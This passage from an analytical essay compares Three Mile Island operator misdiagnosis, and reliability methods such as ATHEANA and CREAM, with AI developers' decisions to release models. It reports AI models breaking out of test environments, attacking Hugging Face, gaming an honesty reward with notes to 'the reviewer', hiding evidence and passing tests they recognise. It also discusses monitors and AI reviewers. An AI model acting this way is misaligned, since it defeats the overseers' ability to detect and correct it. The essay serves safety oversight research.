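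| Clearly bad | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.014 |

The total failure probability is 0.074, or about one misaligned model in 14. Mixed signals occur in fewer than a third of cases but account for about four fifths of the failures. If their probability were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the total would rise to 0.128. That could happen without anyone's judgment getting worse, for instance if models became harder to monitor, as AISI reports is happening.

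The total is only as reliable as the list of contexts, and the table has no row for a misaligned model that passes every test. Suppose this happens 10% of the time, leaving 60% for clearly bad signals. If the developer carries on in 95% of the cases in this new row and fails to correct the mistake in 80% of those, the row contributes 0.076 and the total becomes 0.148, twice the original. A developer would find this row the hardest to fill in, because by definition it knows of no such models.

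The correction factor is also doubtful. The table uses 0.4 for both kinds of signal, but mixed signals might stay mixed, and the same staff would then read them the same way a month later. With 0.6 for mixed signals and 0.1 for clearly bad ones, the total is about 0.094. The Halden results are a reason not to assume too readily that a misreading will persist, since all seven crews that missed the first chance to start feed and bleed took the second. New information helped those crews, but a developer would have to look for it.

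### Scoring the choice with CREAM

A CREAM analyst would skip the search for misleading situations and rate the conditions under which Anthropic's staff made the choice. These ratings are judgments based on what the company has published.

| Condition | Level | Reason | Effect on reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organization | Efficient | A written policy and regular risk reports, but also a commercial interest in releasing | Not significant |
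| Working conditions | Compatible | Noise and lighting hardly matter to a decision like this | Not significant |
| Panel and support | Inappropriate | The evaluations left out the situation that mattered | Reduced |
| Procedures | Acceptable | The policy covers releases in general, not a choice between two close versions | Not significant |
| Number of goals | More than capacity | Staff had to trade alignment against usability | Reduced |
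| Available time | Adequate | Weeks, not minutes | Improved |
| Time of day | Day | No real counterpart | Not significant |
| Training | Inadequate | Staff could not practise on choices with a known right answer | Reduced |
| Collaboration | Efficient | No published sign of trouble | Not significant |

Three conditions reduce reliability and one improves it, and none of the corrections applies. The staff were therefore in the opportunistic mode, with a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.5. The furnace operator who had to restart without a written procedure had the same counts, which suggests that the result depends little on the task.

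The extended version of CREAM gives a more precise but less reliable number. For interpretation, having too many goals doubles the probability of failure, adequate time halves it, and inadequate training multiplies it by 5, for a total weight of 5. The probability of a faulty diagnosis is then 0.2 × 5 = 1, which would mean Anthropic was certain to get it wrong. If the analyst scores the training as "adequate, limited experience", which is just as defensible for people who had evaluated many earlier models, the probability falls to 0.2. If the analyst also classifies the error as a "decision error" rather than a faulty diagnosis, it falls to 0.01.

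The evaluations don't affect any of these results, because CREAM leaves the panel out of its calculation of interpretation failures. The results would be the same whether the tests covered the dangerous situation or missed it. This was an odd gap in the method for the valve light, but it leaves out most of the problem when a decision rests almost wholly on test results.

Some of the nine conditions have little or no counterpart in a developer's decision. Time of day represents the effect of night work on alertness, which is irrelevant to a choice that many people make over several weeks. Working conditions are barely more relevant. The number of goals is a poor match, because CREAM's levels describe whether people have too many goals to attend to, while Anthropic's difficulty was that two goals conflicted. CREAM also has no place to record that the decision-makers profit from one of the answers,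 except by lowering the rating of the whole organization.

### Similarities to the control room

The reactor crew and the developer both act on a measurement that stands in for something they cannot observe. Anthropic's alignment scores may reflect a model's dispositions in most of its work but not its behavior when it is given an impossible task, much as the pressurizer level stopped indicating how much water the reactor held. The readings still look normal when this happens, so the people relying on them get no warning.

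Both the crew and Anthropic had a familiar explanation for the contrary evidence. The crew knew that the discharge pipe was always warm, and Anthropic knew that training runs always vary. Such explanations are usually right, but they can also explain away a long series of small signs. If each of five successive models is half a standard deviation worse than the one before, no comparison between consecutive models will look unusual, but the fifth model will be two standard deviations worse than the first. This does not seem to have happened across Anthropic's models as a whole, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5. But a developer that compares each model mainly with its predecessor would have trouble noticing such a decline.

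Evidence that appears to come from several sources can depend on just one. Anthropic's argument that risk is low relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. As thezvi points out, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The absence of bad behaviour in the audit, in training and in everyday use is therefore much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, just as one faulty transmitter can shift the readings on several gauges.

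People in both settings also had reasons to carry on. The crew had been trained to avoid filling the pressurizer. At Anthropic, employees wanted a usable model, and the company expected its customers to want one too. Such pressure can affect the rules as well as how people read the evidence. At Three Mile Island, operators had let the discharge pipe exceed its written temperature limit for weeks because the heat seemed harmless. If a model technically crosses one of a company's risk thresholds in a way that seems harmless, thezvi expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying the change was meant to track the danger more closely. The revision may be an improvement, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new limit is better or just more convenient for the company.

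Developers can resist the pressure. Axios noted that when Anthropic published its August report, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

### How a model differs from a reactor

ATHEANA analysts can estimate how often a reading will mislead operators from ordinary records of how often gauges stick, because a relief valve behaves the same whether or not anyone is looking at the panel. But a misaligned model that recognizes a test may behave well because it is being tested, so how often the test misleads depends on the hidden state that the developer is trying to diagnose. Retraining can also change what an indication means. Developers who train away a suspicious line of reasoning may lose it as a warning sign, whereas repairing a leak does not alter the pressure gauge.

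Developers have far more time than a reactor crew to diagnose a problem. They can rerun an incident, train a branch of the model or call in outsiders. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release, though it tested the model's research abilities, not its alignment. But the extra time didn't help Anthropic during the seven months when the January incident went unread, because nobody there knew there was anything to diagnose.

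Engineers eventually opened the Three Mile Island reactor and saw how much of the core had melted. Nobody can inspect a model's dispositions as directly. Anthropic is only "reasonably confident" that removing the environments was a mistake. If a misaligned model never encounters the situation that would trigger its misaligned behavior, it will leave the same record as a sound model, and its developer will count the release as a success.

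This makes error rates very hard to collect. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from Anthropic explained that the company writes "risk reports" and not "safety cases" because safety cases in other fields often rest on decades of frequency statistics, and AI safety is "not there yet". Suppose observers somehow agreed that one of 20 release decisions had been a mistake. The Halden researchers' formula would give an error rate of 1.5/21, or about 7%, with a 90% range from roughly 1% to 18%. This estimate also assumes that the 20 decisions were alike, but models and tests change every few months. Researchers have tested auditors on models with planted flaws, but they have not tested the executives who must weigh an auditor's findings against a launch date.

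The two errors are also closer in severity than in a reactor emergency. Overfilling the circuit is much less serious than melting the core, so a crew in doubt should keep injecting water. A developer that stops whenever the signals are mixed will stop many sound models. To extend the invented example, suppose that 5% of models are misaligned, that sound models give mixed signals just as often as misaligned ones, and that the developer now stops every time the signals are mixed instead of half the time. The new rule removes the first row of the table, which prevents uncorrected bad decisions for 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.3%, of all models. It also stops additional sound models, amounting to 0.95 × 0.15, or about 14%, of all models. The developer therefore stops about 48 additional sound models for each bad decision it avoids. If only 1% of models are misaligned, it stops almost 250.

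A ratio of 48 to 1 is easy to accept if the harm to be avoided is a catastrophe and a stop means a delay of a few weeks, but harder to accept if the likely harm is more like what Mythos 5 did to the security company whose database it entered. Redwood Research has argued that the quality of current alignment assessments is not yet critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Neither ATHEANA nor CREAM helps with this part of the decision, since both estimate how often people fail to take a needed action or take a harmful one, not how bad each kind of failure is.

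## What reduces misdiagnosis

In October 1980 the NRC collected its new requirements for American reactors in NUREG-0737. About two years later, a letter to plant owners signed by Eisenhut spelled out the requirements for displays, control room design and accident instruments, in *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements. Requirements for emergency response capability*. Most plants made the changes within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell which changes worked.

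American power reactors had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in roughly their first 400 reactor-years, and have had none in the more than 4,000 since. If the accident rate had never changed, a single accident in 4,400 reactor-years would have had a one in eleven chance of falling in the first 400. The record therefore suggests an improvement but doesn't prove it. Evidence about particular changes comes mostly from simulators and a few real events.

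### New instruments, advisers and training

The NRC required every plant to show the position of its relief and safety valves in the control room, so that crews would no longer assume a valve had closed because it had been commanded to close. The Halden experiment, in which only the crews with a correct indicator stopped the leak in time, is good evidence that this helps. But the same result shows how much harm a position indicator can do when it fails. A switch on the valve's stem will read "closed" even if the disc has broken off the stem, whereas an acoustic sensor would still detect the leak from the sound of flow in the pipe.

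Plants also had to install meters showing how close the coolant was to boiling:

margin = boiling point at the current pressure − coolant temperature

Coolant at 580°F is about 65°F below boiling at 2,155 psi but only about 2°F below it at 1,350 psi. The Three Mile Island crew had both temperature and pressure readings on the panel in 1979 but did not compare them. A subcooling meter makes the comparison automatically and displays the margin. The case for the meter rests more on physics than on trials with crews, and a wrong pressure reading makes the displayed margin wrong too. If the gauge were stuck at 1,600 psi when the true pressure was 1,350, the meter would show a margin of 25°F instead of about 2°F. A pressure gauge that read too high helped to mislead the Fort Calhoun crew in 1992.

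The safety parameter display puts on one screen the few readings that show whether fission has stopped, the core is being cooled, and the primary circuit and containment are intact. It is meant for a crew facing a hundred alarms while important gauges are behind the panel. The evidence that it helps is weaker. At Halden, several crews never called up the trend that would have shown that the level gauges were stuck, or were too busy to think about it.

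The shift technical adviser, an engineer who advises the supervisor but does not operate any equipment, is a remedy for fixation. In the simulator study by Roth and colleagues, crews that corrected a poor explanation did so when someone other than the person who proposed it spoke up. But an adviser must also be believed, and the one at Fort Calhoun was not. In 1985 the NRC began letting a licensed senior operator double as the adviser, which made the adviser somewhat less independent.

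Simulator training teaches operators to recognise patterns they would otherwise first meet in an accident. The Halden crews had practised closing the block valve, but this did not prepare them for an indicator that was wrong. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews research on pilots, which suggests that training works better when the automation fails during an exercise than when instructors only warn that it might.

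### Procedures keyed to symptoms

Before 1979, a plant had a separate emergency procedure for each kind of accident. The crew had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. Symptom-based procedures start from the conditions that keep the core safe, whatever has gone wrong.

At most American pressurized-water plants, every emergency shutdown now leads to the same opening procedure. The crew confirm that fission has stopped, that the safety equipment has power and that injection is running if needed. They then look for signs of the main types of accident, such as radiation in the steam lines. Meanwhile, someone, often the technical adviser, repeatedly checks six "critical safety functions" in a fixed order: stopping fission, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel from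 cracking, protecting the containment building, and keeping enough water in the circuit. The answers to a few yes-or-no questions about the readings determine each function's colour. If a function is red, the crew stop what they are doing and turn to the procedure for restoring it, even if they are sure they are dealing with something else.

Plants of the Three Mile Island type use a shorter list of symptoms. One rule requires the crew to start full high-pressure injection if the margin to boiling disappears, and to keep it on until the margin returns. On March 28 the margin reached zero about five and a half minutes into the accident. Under this rule, a high pressurizer level would not have been enough reason to reduce injection. The crew could have kept the core covered even while mistakenly believing that the relief valve was shut.

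The rule works because the same action is right for nearly every leak:

| Where the water is going | First action | What the crew still have to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out of a stuck relief valve | Inject | That closing the block valve will end the leak |
| Out of a broken pipe inside containment | Inject | Little at first, because pumps can reuse the water that collects in the sump |
| Through a broken steam generator tube | Inject | Which steam generator to isolate |
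| Into a low-pressure system outside containment | Inject | Where the leak is, before the stored water runs out |

To choose the first action, the crew need an indication of whether the core is well cooled. An indication that distinguishes a stuck valve from a broken pipe is often much harder to get, and the crew don't need it for that choice.

Someone had to check in advance that the actions suited all these cases. The NRC ran its own computer analyses of selected accidents and compared them with those the reactor suppliers were using to write procedures. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in 1999 that the industry had considered many deviations from expected plant behaviour while developing the procedures, and advised ATHEANA's developers to draw on that work. The procedure writers had already done part of the search that ATHEANA prescribes, to make the deviations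 matter less.

Crews still need a diagnosis to complete their response, as the last column of the table shows. They also need one to notice when a symptom is false, as with the stuck level gauges at Halden. Deciding when to stop injection takes judgment too, because if a broken steam pipe has only cooled and shrunk the water, continued injection can overfill the circuit and put a cold reactor vessel under high pressure. Some steps are also wrong for the situation, like the one in the simulator study that would have cut off the feedwater.

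In that study, symptom-based procedures would eventually have protected the core even for the crews that never found the leaking relief valve. The procedures therefore seem mainly to limit the harm a misdiagnosis does, and there is much less evidence that they prevent misdiagnosis.

### What AI developers have adopted

The closest AI counterpart is a rule that stops a test when a defined event occurs, whatever the explanation. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic introduced an automatic stop for its own security tests. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Nobody has to decide first whether the model sincerely believes it is in a simulation, the question Anthropic got wrong in July. The company applied a similar rule to its riskier training environments. Its policy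 on halting a whole model still relies largely on judgment.

In February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding many caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the model had learned these habits. It could do this without fully explaining the habits, but it needed a full explanation to keep them from returning, because it had to know which environments to change.

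Outside organizations that test pre-release Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow a set of practices, which Anthropic says it follows too. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. The second becomes false, and a model that believes the prompt has reason to think the internet it sees is fake. Testers should also verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and confirm that the task can be solved, since models tend to look for ways around impossible tasks.

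Anthropic has also made three kinds of simulated scenario a standard part of its testing before release. They include security exercises with no permitted solution, set on a realistic imitation of the internet, and a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating, and that variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

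The variant makes the clean results more informative because it shows that the test can catch at least one bad model. A model with the variant's 38% attack rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing ten independent runs without attacking. But the variant was not trained to hide its behaviour, and a misaligned model that recognized the simulation might pass all ten. Anthropic admits that the AI-written messages from simulated people may reveal that the scenario is a simulation.

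Whether reviewers should see a model's reasoning depends on the case. Hiding it made an AI reviewer far more suspicious of Mythos 5's actions. With the internal research model, the reviewer found nothing wrong in the actions alone and raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it caused. It therefore seems best to review a transcript both with and without the reasoning, and to look more closely when the two reviews differ. Anthropic has tried this on past incidents and promises reviews that biased reasoning cannot sway so easily, but this is still some way short of a standing practice.

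### What is still only proposed

The NRC could order plants to change, but Anthropic's measures are voluntary. Most of them do not yet have counterparts in a public system of investigation.

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. Companies would log every case in which an agent acts against its users' intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the investigations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). In a report that May, METR had counted 44 such cases across four companies.

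An investigation would first establish what happened: which models took part, what safeguards were running, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and examine whether the developer's planned fix would remove that cause or only correct this instance of the behaviour. The last question matters most when deciding whether to retrain.

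METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough inquiries would include retraining a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Anthropic and OpenAI have each agreed to parts of this for particular incidents, but no company is obliged to do so after future incidents.

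In October, METR added that developers should protect the tools that record what their models do as carefully as critical security systems, because models have begun to cover up evidence. Reactor crews did not face this problem, since their instruments could fail but the reactor could not alter the records.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* argues for borrowing from aviation and healthcare, where formal systems collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents. Three Mile Island supports this, since one widely circulated account of Davis-Besse might have helped the crew more than any new gauge.

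Common Dreams reported that two experts want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident, since no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) go further, arguing that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This slightly overstates the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. The claim fits Anthropic's incidents better, because the company itself had overlooked them for months.

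### False alarms and delay

A sensitive alarm is useful only if people still respond to it after many false ones. Operators at Three Mile Island had stopped treating the hot discharge pipe as a warning. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training process. Automated checks flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This will take more staff time, and staff may come to resent the rule if most flags really are false.

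In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first pass left 9.2 million for closer review, or about 2.3 million for each of the four incidents. That was too many for people to read, so Claude read them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that many false positives would make it infeasible to investigate a model's motives in detail, because each case takes so much labour.

The other major drawback is delay. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after repairs. After the July disclosures it paused its riskier environments for several weeks. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A developer that had to wait for the full investigation before acting would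 be like a reactor crew that waited to find the leak before injecting water.

Developers can take less drastic steps while the diagnosis is uncertain. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* objects to treating the choice as one between carrying on and withdrawing a model. A developer can accept a less useful model in exchange for closer supervision, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. Like injecting water into a reactor, these steps make sense under several diagnoses. They are less adequate if the developer could not reverse the suspected harm.

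### When the reviewers lean on AI

Relying on AI to read the evidence creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for evidence. Stein distinguishes between overlooking a problem because the aid did not flag it and following the aid's wrong advice despite contrary evidence.

The best measurements of what reduces misdiagnosis come from medicine. In a randomized study of clinicians in 13 American states, advice from an accurate AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. Explanations hardly helped, since the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when it gave them. In cockpit simulations, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they would never do so.

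The harm in the medical study is 2.6 to 3.9 times the benefit, depending on which benefit one uses, though Stein describes it as more than three times. Even so, by a rough calculation, assistance raises average accuracy unless the aid is biased in more than about 20 to 28% of cases, assuming a loss of 11.3 points when it is biased and a gain of 2.9 to 4.4 points otherwise. The average is less reassuring for a developer, who cares most about the rare misaligned model. If the AI reviewer gets that model wrong, as one did with Mythos 5, the human checking it will probably get it wrong too.

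More time doesn't remove the problem. Safety reviewers at a nuclear regulator may have months, but in that time they learn that an aid that is right 95% of the time is seldom worth checking, and they lose the skill to do the work without it. Adding colleagues may not help either. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that the automation had missed. People who felt personally accountable for the result, however, made fewer errors of both kinds. Stein concedes that nuclear regulators have only begun to use such tools and provide little direct evidence, so the argument is mostly a forecast from other fields.

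The remedies in the paper are also proposals. For findings that matter to safety, a qualified person would form a view before seeing the AI's output. Named individuals would answer for each judgment, and staff would regularly do some reviews without AI. Stein would not require independent review for every finding, because no developer could do it for 9.2 million transcripts, but a developer could do it for the few dozen on which a release depends. Stein also suggests inserting deliberate errors into the material and counting how many the reviewers catch. A developer could plant transcripts of known misbehaviour among those its AI tools had cleared. If the catch rate fell from one month to the next, the developer would learn, before a real case was missed, that its reviewers had stopped checking carefully.
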